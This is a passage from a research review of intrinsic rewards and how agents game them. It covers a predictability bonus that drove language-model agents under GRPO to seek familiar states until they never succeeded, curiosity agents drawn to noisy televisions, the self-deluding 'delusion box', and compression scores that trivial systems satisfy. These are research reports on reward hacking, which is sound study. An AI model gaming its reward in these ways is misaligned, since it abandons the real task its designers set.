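Designers rarely reward predictability alone. More often, they add a small predictability bonus to a task reward, hoping to speed up learning. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how even a very small bonus of this kind can dominate the agent's behavior.

Wang trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points and failure earned none. At each step the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and the objects in view, and a program checked the prediction. The model received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the total bonus can never exceed 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

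The trouble came from the training method, GRPO, which scores the model's attempts relative to one another. It takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. When every attempt fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and nearly all the remaining variation can come from the prediction bonus. If s is an attempt's accumulated change in accuracy and the bonus is λs, the normalised score is

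(λs − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The division cancels the coefficient λ, so it restores the bonus to full size however small the designer makes it, as long as the bonus still outweighs the other small terms in the score. Wang measured training signals of 5 to 9 in all-failure groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division. The model then learned to seek familiar, predictable situations, which made it fail more often and so produced more all-failure groups.

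All eleven runs that kept this bonus under standard GRPO collapsed. The ALFWorld runs ended with almost perfect prediction and no successes, and episodes ran to the 50-step limit. Reducing λ tenfold made no difference. Nothing Wang tried, including removing the bonus, restored a collapsed model.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction bonus. But a model trained without the division and without the bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus had contributed nothing. Many of these comparisons rest on single training runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between about 50% and zero is far too large to be noise. Predictable situations were always the easiest way to earn the bonus, and the division determined whether the bonus mattered enough for the model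 to seek them out.

### Predictive information as a remedy

Predictive information should rule out the dark room because one of its two terms rewards varied readings and the other rewards predictable ones. A robot in a dark room gets constant readings, so it scores zero.

Nihat Ay, Ralf Der, Georg Martius and their colleagues used predictive information to drive robots that had no task. Ay and colleagues had found that, in simple linear systems, a controller that maximises predictive information comes to resonate with an oscillation latent in its environment. Martius and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots with many joints. Because these robots' behaviour keeps changing, they measured predictive information over a short moving window, given the state at the start of the window.

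For a single neuron whose sensor reads back its own last output, the measure reduces to ½ ln(1 + L²), where L is how strongly a small change in the current reading affects the next one. To raise it, the controller has to amplify small fluctuations, which makes the robot's behavior less stable. Under this rule the neuron never settles, and its output swings between positive and negative values, similar to the strictly alternating stream that scored highest in the earlier four-stream example.

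The same rule produced much more interesting behavior in complicated bodies. One robot, the Armband, is a closed ring with 18 joints, each controlled by a separate neuron that receives only that joint's position. With fixed settings, the ring hardly went anywhere. When the rule adjusted the neurons quickly enough, the joints began to move in coordination, and the ring rolled along, climbed over obstacles and reversed when it hit a wall. The ring stopped when the experimenters switched the rule off.

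A simulated humanoid with 17 joints spent 40 minutes in each of four settings: starting on flat ground, hanging from a bungee cord, holding on to a high bar, and lying in a narrow pit. Its controllers' parameters ended up similar within a setting and different between settings, even though the robot sensed only its own joint angles. Over a few seconds, its movements followed simple coordinated patterns, and over longer periods it passed through many of them.

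These are real achievements for a rule that contains no description of the robot or of any task, but they are weaker evidence for predictive information as an objective, for two reasons. First, Martius and colleagues dropped the predictability term from the update rule, on the assumption that the controller's settings don't affect the noise. In practice, the rule promoted only variety, and the body and the very simple controller kept the movements orderly. Second, the rule changed the controller so fast that it never settled at an optimum. A slower and more thorough search might find an optimum with dull behavior that these robots never had time to reach.

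### Three tasks with a bonus for predictive information

Zahedi, Martius and Ay asked whether the lively behaviour helps a robot learn something useful. They added one-step predictive information to the reward for three tasks and varied its weight. For comparison, they tried a bonus for entropy alone, which rewards variety and ignores predictability.

The first task was the pole-balancing one described earlier, in which success conflicts with the bonus. In the controller they analyse most closely, the bonus still sped up learning over roughly the first 4,000 of 10,000 updates, but the advantage then faded. With the bonus at 5% of the maximum task reward, the controller fell behind one trained with no bonus, and the small gains at lower weights were not statistically significant. The entropy bonus improved both the speed of learning and the final result at every weight they tried.

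In the second task, a six-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground. The reward was the distance covered, so every small improvement in gait raised the score. Neither bonus had any noticeable effect.

In the third and hardest task, a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled arena and received no reward until it was outside. The table compares training without a bonus to training with a predictive information bonus weighted at 1% of the maximum task reward.

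| Wall height | Updates needed without the bonus | Updates needed with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The bonus helped more when the wall was higher. However, robots trained with a bonus ended up performing no better than those trained without one, and in some settings they performed worse. On this task, the entropy bonus gave much the same results as the predictive information bonus.

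Zahedi and colleagues' explanation is probably right. When the task reward is zero almost everywhere, random changes to the controller give the robot nothing to learn from, and a bonus for variety keeps it moving until it finds the reward. After that, the bonus still rewards variety that the task doesn't need, so they suggest reducing its weight over time. Predictive information matched or trailed entropy in every case, so rewarding predictability as well as variety brought no benefit over rewarding variety alone on any of the three tasks.

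They also suggest combining the two rewards in some other way than addition, for example by multiplying them. An evolutionary experiment tried this.

### Evolved brains that needed memory

In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2016) evolved small digital brains in which deterministic logic gates connect on/off neurons. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 10,000 generations, with 128 runs per condition. They used two tasks that no purely reactive brain can solve.

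In the first task, blocks fall diagonally towards the agent one at a time, and it has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent's few sensors cannot show where a block is heading, so it has to compare what it senses now with what it sensed before. The score is the number of correct responses in 80 trials. In earlier work, only about 10% of populations had found a perfect solution, and the rest usually got stuck at around 80% of the maximum.

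The second task was to produce an unpredictable string of bits. The brain's only input was a clock bit that alternated between 0 and 1 for 500 steps. The evaluator compressed the brain's output with the Lempel-Ziv-Welch algorithm, which replaces repeated patterns with short references, and counted the symbols in the result. A constant or regular output compresses to very few symbols and scores badly. Passing the clock bit straight through also scores badly, because the copy is just as regular. The brain has no internal source of randomness, so it needs memory and fairly elaborate logic to score well.

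Schossau and colleagues then tested eight auxiliary measures, each of which describes how a brain is built or how it processes information, without reference to how well it does the task. The combined fitness was

fitness = 1.1^(task score) × (measure / its maximum + 1)

Raising a measure from zero to a tenth of its maximum multiplies a brain's fitness by 1.1, the same gain as one more correct block, and reaching the maximum doubles its fitness, the same gain as about seven more. This bonus was meant to preserve mutations that improve the brain's machinery before they improve its score. The risk is that evolution gives up correct blocks for a higher measure.

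| Auxiliary measure | What raises it | Catching blocks | Unpredictable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome length | More room to encode logic gates | Helped | Helped |
| Network diameter | Longer routes between neurons | Helped | Helped |
| Integrated information | Processing that the neurons taken singly don't account for | Helped | Helped |
| Representation | Internal states that reflect the world beyond what the sensors show | Helped | Does not apply |
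| Sparseness | Fewer connections | Helped | Hurt |
| Connectedness | More connections | Hurt | Helped |
| Predictive information, sensors to next sensors | Readings that vary but follow from the last ones | Hurt | Hurt |
| Predictive information, sensors to next actions | Actions that vary but follow from the last readings | Hurt | Hurt |

The comparison is with evolution on the task score alone. Both predictive-information measures reduced the number of perfect performers on both tasks, and Schossau and colleagues advise against using them in environments of this kind. (They list connectedness among the generally helpful measures in their conclusions, although they report that it did worse than the task score alone at catching blocks.)

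Predictive information favours reactive behaviour because it compares only neighbouring moments. One version measures how well sensor readings predict actions. If the sensors show patterns A and B equally often, a reactive brain that always goes left on A and right on B scores 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, because the reading determines the action. A brain with memory may go left or right on either pattern, depending on where the block was a moment ago. If each action is equally common under each pattern, the reading doesn't help predict the action and the score is 0 bits, even though only the brain with memory can tell which way the block is moving.

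The conflict is even stronger in the second task. A brain that repeats the clock bit one step later gets the full bit of predictive information, but its output compresses to almost nothing. The measure therefore rewards the pass-through solution that the compression score punishes. The sensor-to-sensor version also hurt performance on this task, which is harder to explain. The only input is a clock that the brain does not control, so the measure should be about the same for every brain and hardly affect selection.

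Schossau and colleagues suggest that a longer time delay, or a version that accounts for the previous action, might work better on tasks that need memory. The block-catching results give this idea some support, because the representation measure, which measures the information a brain holds about the world beyond its current sensor readings, helped on that task.

Finally, they removed the task score from the fitness function and selected for one auxiliary measure at a time. Each measure rose, as expected. Performance on the unpredictable-output task barely changed under any of them, even those that had helped when combined with the task score. Selecting for integrated information produced a detectable but very small improvement.

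## What happens when agents are rewarded for surprising inputs?

An agent rewarded for surprise has a reason to leave the dark room, because a blank wall soon stops surprising it. This reward often produces exploration, but it also draws agents towards noise, which stays surprising however long they watch it. Researchers have been trying to solve this problem since 1991.

### Prediction error as a reward

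In the usual set-up, the agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its current observation and action. The intrinsic reward at each step is the model's error, which can be measured as the code length of the new observation or its squared distance from the prediction. As the model improves in familiar places, the reward there falls, so the agent can earn more by going somewhere new.

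In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for surprising inputs. The agents received neither the game score nor any signal that a game had ended. One version still scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learns to keep the ball in play. Seeking surprise therefore leads to good play in Breakout, much as avoiding it does in Tetris. Burda and colleagues suspect that surprise-seeking agents score well partly because designers lay out games to keep offering players something new.

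Rewarding an agent for surprising inputs can lead it to prefer noise. Suppose an agent can either explore a corridor or watch someone flip a fair coin. Each step in the corridor takes 5 bits to record at first, but the corridor follows fixed rules, so the agent's model eventually brings this down to 0. No model can do better than give heads a probability of 1/2, so each flip always takes 1 bit. Once a step in the corridor takes less than 1 bit, the agent earns more reward by watching the coin.

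An agent with a perfect model still earns an expected reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it will seek out whatever has the highest entropy. Burda and colleagues point out that even a process that isn't truly random looks random if the model is too weak to learn its rules or the sensors miss the information that would explain it.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they built a 3D maze with nine rooms to show it. The agent could move forwards, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a point only when it reached the goal. Agents trained only on this reward did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

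The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. Burda and colleagues show the slowdown in learning curves but do not quantify it.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the same effect on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the boundary and takes 35,000 steps, after which Bhaskara and Wang measure its model's prediction error on the left half. A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

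The agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the predictable left half within the first few thousand steps. Its final error was 7.11, so its model had learned essentially nothing about that half. An agent that moved at random ended with an error of 2.35.

### Robots evolved for varied sensations

A fitness function can also reward variety directly, without a predictive model. In *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010) evolved controllers for a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors. A clustering algorithm grouped similar combinations of sensor and motor values into states. The fitness function was the entropy of the robot's visits to these states over 2,000 time steps, using the share of time spent in each state as its probability. A robot that sits still scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among 16 states scores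 4 bits. Without the grouping, every distinct reading would count as a separate state, and almost every moving robot would score log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, so selection could not distinguish between them.

Delarboulas and colleagues compared this entropy score with novelty search, which rewarded controllers for ending up far from where others had ended. They ran each method 11 times in two mazes, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and measured how much of the maze the robots visited at least ten times. In the medium maze, coverage across all controllers was about 55% with the entropy score and 49% with novelty search. For the 100 best controllers alone, it was 13% with the entropy score and 21% with novelty search. The entropy score closed this gap in the harder maze, where different areas looked more distinct to the sensors. This is a good result for a method that used only the robot's own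 readings, since novelty search also needed each robot's position.

They warn that the entropy score could reward degenerate behaviour, such as a robot dancing in front of a wall or in a corner. Any repeated movement through varied readings scores well, even if the robot goes nowhere. They do not report seeing this, but they did see a milder distortion, in which robots stayed close to the walls because open floor always produced the same readings.

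A second fitness function pooled each robot's states with those of its ancestors, so a robot scored higher by finding states that its lineage had rarely or never visited. This should have made a repeated dance less rewarding with each generation. However, the highest-scoring controllers were mostly the last to evolve, and they explored little besides the corners of the maze.

The mazes contained nothing like the television, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of noise. Delarboulas and colleagues argue that occasional sensor errors would hardly matter, because they create states that the robot visits very rarely. But a steady source of random readings could spread a motionless robot's time over many states and bring its score close to the maximum.

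### Agents that seek knowledge

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, the only one of their four that avoids constant use of the delusion box, is also rewarded for surprise. Its utility is higher when its prior gave a lower probability to the history it ends up with, so it chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs. The delusion box cannot surprise the agent because the agent writes the box's program and already knows what the box will show. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said more generally that an agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment but cannot surprise itself with knowledge it already has.

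Orseau also conceded in the interview that this agent works only in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which one could reasonably call self-delusion.

The mistake comes from treating all improbable inputs alike. In a deterministic world, each of the agent's hypotheses either predicts an input with certainty or rules it out, so an input is surprising only if it eliminates some of them. In a noisy world, an input can be improbable under every hypothesis without eliminating any.

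For example, suppose an agent gives two hypotheses a probability of 1/2 each. If it opens a door, it will see red under one hypothesis and blue under the other. If it watches a television, it will see one of 256 equally likely patterns under either hypothesis.

| Action | Surprise, bits | Reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 1 | 1 |
| Watch the television | 8 | 0 |

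The original knowledge-seeking agent watches the television. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced its reward with information gain, the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. The new agent opens the door instead of watching the television. They show that it does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions that would trap it permanently.

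The change matters much less in deterministic worlds. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent eventually behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared simplified versions of the agents in 10 × 10 mazes, averaging over 50 simulations. Each maze had a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stood on it. In one condition, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. After finding it, they had nothing left to learn, but its random rewards still produced an average of about 0.81 bits of surprise per step. The surprise-seeking agents therefore stayed at the dispenser, while the information-seeking agent wandered at random and explored slightly more.

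In another condition, the agents also had to learn the layout, and the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, that agent found the dispenser early but ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. These agents planned only six steps ahead in very small worlds, but they behaved as the theory predicts.

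### What each remedy removes

An agent has to update its belief in every hypothesis after every observation to calculate information gain exactly. This takes too much computation for an agent that learns from camera images with a large neural network. Practical methods instead try to remove the noise from a prediction-error reward or a similar one.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared several of these methods on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's readings with random numbers. The table shows averages over five runs.

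| Source of the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Learning progress, measured against expected error | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

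Bhaskara and Wang's grid gives a second comparison, again over five runs. It leaves out disagreement and controllable features because they tested only rewards that use a single predictive model, with the same inputs and outputs throughout.

| How the agent explores | Final error on the predictable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
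| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise floor | 1.74 |

**Controllable features.** One network learns to infer which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. The agent then predicts only the features that this network uses. This should remove noise that the agent does not cause, such as leaves moving in the wind, because their movement carries no information about the action. It can also discard things that matter but that the agent cannot immediately affect.

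The method fails when the agent's own actions trigger the noise. If one button produces static, keeping the static in its features helps the network identify that the agent pressed the button. An ideal network would record only that static appeared, but trained ones seem to keep some of the random detail too. Burda and colleagues used these features in one of the versions that the television slowed down, and the method had the largest drop on Mountain Car. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) reports the same weakness and describes training noise-proof features as an open problem.

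**Random network distillation (RND)** is the novelty-seeking method compared earlier with surprise minimisation. A fixed network with random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The reward is the second network's error, which falls as the agent meets more similar observations. The second network doesn't have to predict a random future, because the list depends only on an observation the agent already has.

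But every new screen of static is still an unfamiliar observation. On the grid, the method did slightly better than random movement when it received the cell's position, which contains no noise. When it received the pixels, it failed almost as badly as raw prediction error. It therefore works well only if someone has already removed the noise from the input.

**Disagreement among models.** The agent trains several models on the same experience and earns a reward when their predictions differ. After a few coin flips, one model may give heads a probability of 0.3 and another 0.7. After a thousand flips, both probabilities are close to 0.5, so the reward is close to zero. According to *CIG* (2026), the models come to agree about noise but still disagree where they have yet to generalise.

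Disagreement gave the best coverage on Mountain Car without noise and the second best with it. Adding noise still cut its coverage by a third, probably in part because noise keeps the reward high until the models have seen enough of it. Training several models also takes more computation than training one.

**Estimates of irreducible noise.** Another approach is to predict how much error will remain after training and subtract it from the current error. Hou and colleagues tested one such method, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, on images of handwritten digits. A zero always led to the same image, while a one led to a randomly chosen digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both reached zero after about 400 steps, but until then it was higher for the random digits. The method also did poorly on Mountain Car, even without noise.

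Bhaskara and Wang's own method did better on the grid. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after each update of the main model. By step 400, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the predictable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level.

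The critic does not distinguish true randomness from patterns that are too hard for the main model. An agent with a weak model would therefore stop seeking out the digits of π as well as static. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, which is reasonable if the aim is to train that particular model.

**Learning progress.** In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the fall in its prediction error instead of for the error itself. He later developed this idea into compression progress. Static should earn nothing in the long run, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. In the simplest version, the agent measures its error on an observation, updates its model on that observation, and measures the error again.

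On the grid, this simple version was far better than raw prediction error but worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result to the unreliability of a measurement based on one observation. The measurement is probably also biased. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the value is 1, and the prediction moves a tenth of the way towards it. The error on that observation falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05. If the next value is 0, the prediction falls from 0.55 to 0.495 and the agent receives another 0.055. The agent is rewarded for progress both times, although the model has only followed the latest random value.

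Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict how large an error the previous version of the model would make in a given situation, then reward the agent when the current error is lower than this prediction. This avoids relying on a single earlier error. In the digit test, the reward reached zero for both kinds of image after about 150 steps. They also tried a 3D maze with 2,176 positions in three conditions: no noise, a wall of flickering pixels, and random photographs that appeared whenever the agent stood idle. Their agent visited 1,348 positions on average, 95 more than the next best method. In the Atari game Space Invaders, random photographs lowered its score by only 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best without noise dropped to zero.

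These are the strongest results for any of the remedies, but without noise, four rival methods covered more of Mountain Car than learning progress did. With noise, learning progress covered 67% and disagreement covered 61%, but the standard deviation for learning progress was almost 15 points, so five runs are too few to say which is better.

### How far the problem is solved

Some methods can explore simple test environments despite noise, but none has been shown to work reliably in general. Hou and colleagues still call noise-robust exploration an open problem. Bhaskara and Wang have tested their method only on the grid. The Atari experiments are more demanding, but the experimenters added the noise themselves and only when the agent idled, so the agent could avoid it by never idling. Noise mixed into everything a robot sees would be a harder test.

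Researchers increasingly agree that agents should be rewarded for their own improvement. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which discusses agents built on language models, lists such a reward among the defining features of computational curiosity.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses which behaviour each reward favours when the agent optimises it perfectly. In one example, a machine's alarm may ring once, after a delay the agent does not know, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play keeps the display showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

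An agent that maximises surprise chooses play, and so does one that maximises a bonus for rarely seen observations, provided the bonus covers at least 64 steps. Empowerment, a reward for the agent's influence over what it will observe, also favours play, because the agent's buttons affect the digits. Better training would not change this behaviour in any of these agents, because their rewards favour it.

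Information gain favours inspection as long as later rewards count for less, but it doesn't distinguish between the modes if they count equally. In the example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately and listening removes the other on average, while an agent in play mode gains the same 2 bits just by listening. Yet after any finite period of silence, the agent in play mode cannot rule out a later ring.

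Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always gives a higher score to a policy that explores strictly better, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability. They also tested two rewards based on how far the agent's beliefs move, and found that these can fail even under those conditions. When the agent could learn either four facts at once or only three of them, one at a time, both rewards were higher for learning three, because three small changes in belief added up to more than one large change.

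## How do trivial systems score well on compression and complexity measures?

Researchers also use compression to score what a system produces, such as a genome, a record of behaviour or a compressed copy of an encyclopedia. Some treat a large compressed file as a sign of complexity, so noise scores well. Others treat a small one as a sign of intelligence, which favours programs that already contain the data.

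### File size as a measure of complexity

Much of the interest in measuring complexity goes back to Tierra, a digital world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, reports that Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on but later stopped producing significant innovations. This disappointment led to research on open-ended evolution, which looks for systems that never stop producing new things. Russell Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002) gives a practical way to compute the complexity of Tierra's organisms. It accepts that neither Tierra nor Avida, a similar world, is open-ended, since both seem to exhaust a fairly simple environment quickly.

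Compressed file size is one of the easiest complexity measures to use, because a digital genome is already a string of symbols and compressors are free. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, but the size of the compressed file plus its decompressor gives an upper limit on it. Researchers also apply the measure to behaviour. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes a world of 512 agents with no explicit fitness function, and uses the compression ratio of the agents' output to measure how varied their policies are.

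Compressed size shares Kolmogorov complexity's flaw of scoring random data highest. The common compressor zlib reduces 1,000 identical bytes to fewer than 20 and a 1,000-byte passage of English to roughly half its size, but it makes 1,000 random bytes slightly longer. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, explains why no better compressor could avoid this. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ archives of n − c bits, and two files cannot share an archive. So at most one file in 2ᶜ can shrink by c bits, and fewer than 0.4% of files can shrink by even one byte. Anything that emits random bits will therefore score close to the maximum almost every time.

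Schossau and colleagues could safely select for output that compressed badly because their digital brains had no random source to exploit. In other experiments, researchers have to deal with noise separately. According to the encyclopedia of the International Society for Artificial Life, proposed measures of open-endedness generally include some way to filter it out.

### Hintze's walking agents

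In 2019 Arend Hintze, a co-author of the Schossau study, published a deliberately simple model in *Open-Endedness for the Sake of Open-Endedness*. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows its genome, a list of left, right and forward moves. The fitness function divides each square's points equally among the agents that cross it, so a square worth 1 point to a lone agent is worth 0.02 points to each of 50 agents. The agents don't affect one another in any other way.

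According to Taylor, the zlib-compressed size of the genomes grew exponentially. The diversity between runs also grew exponentially. Hintze measured this diversity by taking one random genome from each run, counting the single-symbol edits needed to turn one genome into another, and averaging the count over all pairs. Yet the agents only walked about the grid, and Hintze acknowledged that their behaviour was underwhelming.

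Compressed genome size was an outcome measure here and was not part of the fitness function. It rose even though no agent gained offspring by having a genome that was hard to compress, so this isn't a case of evolution gaming a compression score.

The likely reason is that the genomes are long and arbitrary. A random sequence of three equally common moves takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per move, so a genome of 1,000 moves takes about 198 bytes and one of 10,000 takes about 1,980. Because the bits per move have a ceiling, compressed size can keep growing exponentially only if the genomes get longer. Longer walks also cross more squares and earn more points. To avoid the crowd, a walk only has to differ from the others, and arbitrary turns are enough for that. Long arbitrary genomes from separate runs also differ in more places than short ones do, which would raise the diversity measure.

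Hintze argued that the model, though dull, met every requirement for open-ended evolution that earlier work had proposed. He concluded that the requirements were too weak, and that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity more than it needed systems that run forever.

Taylor, whose requirements were among those Hintze used, replied that Hintze had misread some of them. Taylor's main objection, though, is that the model lacks one of the two processes Taylor considers necessary for open-ended evolution. Hintze's agents continue to explore the behaviours the system allows, but they do not discover "door-opening states" that make new kinds of behaviour possible. Each gene stands for one fixed move, and the grid has no physics that would let a combination of moves do something else. In Karl Sims's simulated creatures, by contrast, genes describe bodies and controllers whose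 behaviour depends on how they interact with the simulated world.

Even the exploration is limited, because the rule that turns crowding into points never changes, and neither does the way genomes mutate and produce walks. The number of agents on each square does change as the population evolves, so a walk that scores well now may score badly later.

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, an overview of the field, supports Taylor's distinction. It describes a definition under which continual variation is not enough, because the system is only exploring a space that its designer laid out in advance. The system has to keep innovating, because once an innovation has enlarged the space, exploring the new part counts only as variation.

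Neither Taylor nor Hintze accepts growing genomes as enough, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Taylor better explains why the model is dull, but his explanation is hard to turn into an automatic score, because someone has to describe the kinds of behaviour the system already allows before anyone can identify a new kind. The better definitions Hintze demands are therefore still needed.

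### Endless complexity from a few lines of code

An even simpler system can meet a formal definition of open-endedness. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) begin by defining a system as open-ended, under some measure of complexity, if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. They then observe that a program that lists all strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, ...) is open-ended under Kolmogorov complexity. Only finitely many strings have descriptions shorter than any given length, so a list that never repeats a string must eventually exceed any given level of complexity.

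A program of a few lines can produce strings far more complex than itself because the step number supplies the extra information. Anyone who has the program and the step number t can reproduce the string at that step, so the string is at most a fixed amount more complex than t. Writing t down takes only about log₂ t bits, so complexity grows very slowly. After a million steps the program has only just reached strings of 20 bits, and it needs about 10³⁰ steps to reach strings of 100 bits. However, the definition requires only that complexity keep growing, no matter how slowly.

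Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore propose a stricter rule for growth in complexity, under which complexity must also never fall far. The listing program fails this test because its list includes very simple strings of every length, such as a thousand zeros. But the stricter rule does not help if the measure gives noise a high score, so they combine it with measures that give random strings a low score.

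Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé (2016), in *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution*, try to exclude noise in a different way. They divide the Kolmogorov complexity of a system's whole history by the number of steps, and require that this average never fall and that it eventually exceed any limit. Apart from small fluctuations, noise meets both conditions if the system produces more of it at each step. If a system writes one coin flip at its first step, two at its second, three at its third and so on, its history contains 5,050 flips after 100 steps, or 50.5 per step, and 500.5 per step after 1,000 steps.

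They add a third condition, heredity, because they would hardly call a series of unrelated objects evolution. Heredity requires a system to keep the information needed to get from one stage to the next as small as its other constraints allow. A series of fresh random strings fails because each string has to be described from scratch.

But noise can have heredity too. For example, a string could keep everything it already contains and add one coin flip at each step. Its complexity would grow without limit, by only about one bit per step. This string seems to satisfy the version of the definition that applies to a system's current state, again apart from small fluctuations. A genome that grows by arbitrary mutations, as Hintze's probably did, is similar.

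### Sophistication and logical depth

Two older measures were designed to reflect the intuition that a crystal and a gas are both simple. Moshe Koppel proposed one of them, sophistication. It splits a short description of a string into a program, which holds the structure, and an input, which holds the arbitrary details. The whole description must be within a few bits of the shortest possible one, and the program must halt on every input. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program that meets these conditions.

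For a million coin flips, the program can be "print the input", so the sophistication is tiny even though the input is a million bits long. For a million zeros, the program and the input are both short. A string scores highly only if describing its regularities requires a long program.

Charles Bennett's logical depth is the shortest time in which any nearly minimal program can produce a given string. Random strings are shallow because their shortest programs contain them in full and only have to print them. A string is deep if it has a short description but every nearly minimal program takes a long time to produce it.

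| A million bits of | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Low | Low | Low |
| Coin flips | Highest | Low | Low |
| The end state of a long simulation that starts simply and has no shortcut | Low | Low | High |
| Typical text in a language with a very elaborate grammar | Intermediate | High | Varies |

Neither of the trivial strings in the top two rows scores well on the new measures. But nobody can compute these measures exactly, because both depend on the shortest description of the string, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Researchers can find shorter and shorter descriptions, but they generally can't tell whether they have found the shortest.

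Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a further limit on systems that meet their stricter definition when complexity is measured by sophistication or a variant of logical depth. They treat evolution as a computable process that repeatedly adapts to a changing environment, and show that no algorithm can list all the times at which such a system is adapted. Any algorithm that tries can identify only finitely many of them. An experimenter who built such a system therefore could not write an evaluator that reliably recognised its successes. Their example of such a system is not computable, because running it would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

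They have not proved this for logical depth as Bennett originally defined it, and they acknowledge that his procedure for generating deep strings may be a counterexample to their more general conjecture. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the original measure also depends on the shortest description.

Approximations would bring back the problem of trivial solutions. For example, if an evaluator estimated depth by timing the program that a candidate supplies, a program that wasted time in an empty loop would look deep. The exact definition avoids this by taking the fastest of all nearly minimal programs, but an evaluator cannot search through all of them.

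### Decompressors that contain the data

A measure that rewards shorter codes does not reward noise, and using a fixed file stops a system from choosing easier data. However, the system can still move the data somewhere the score does not count.

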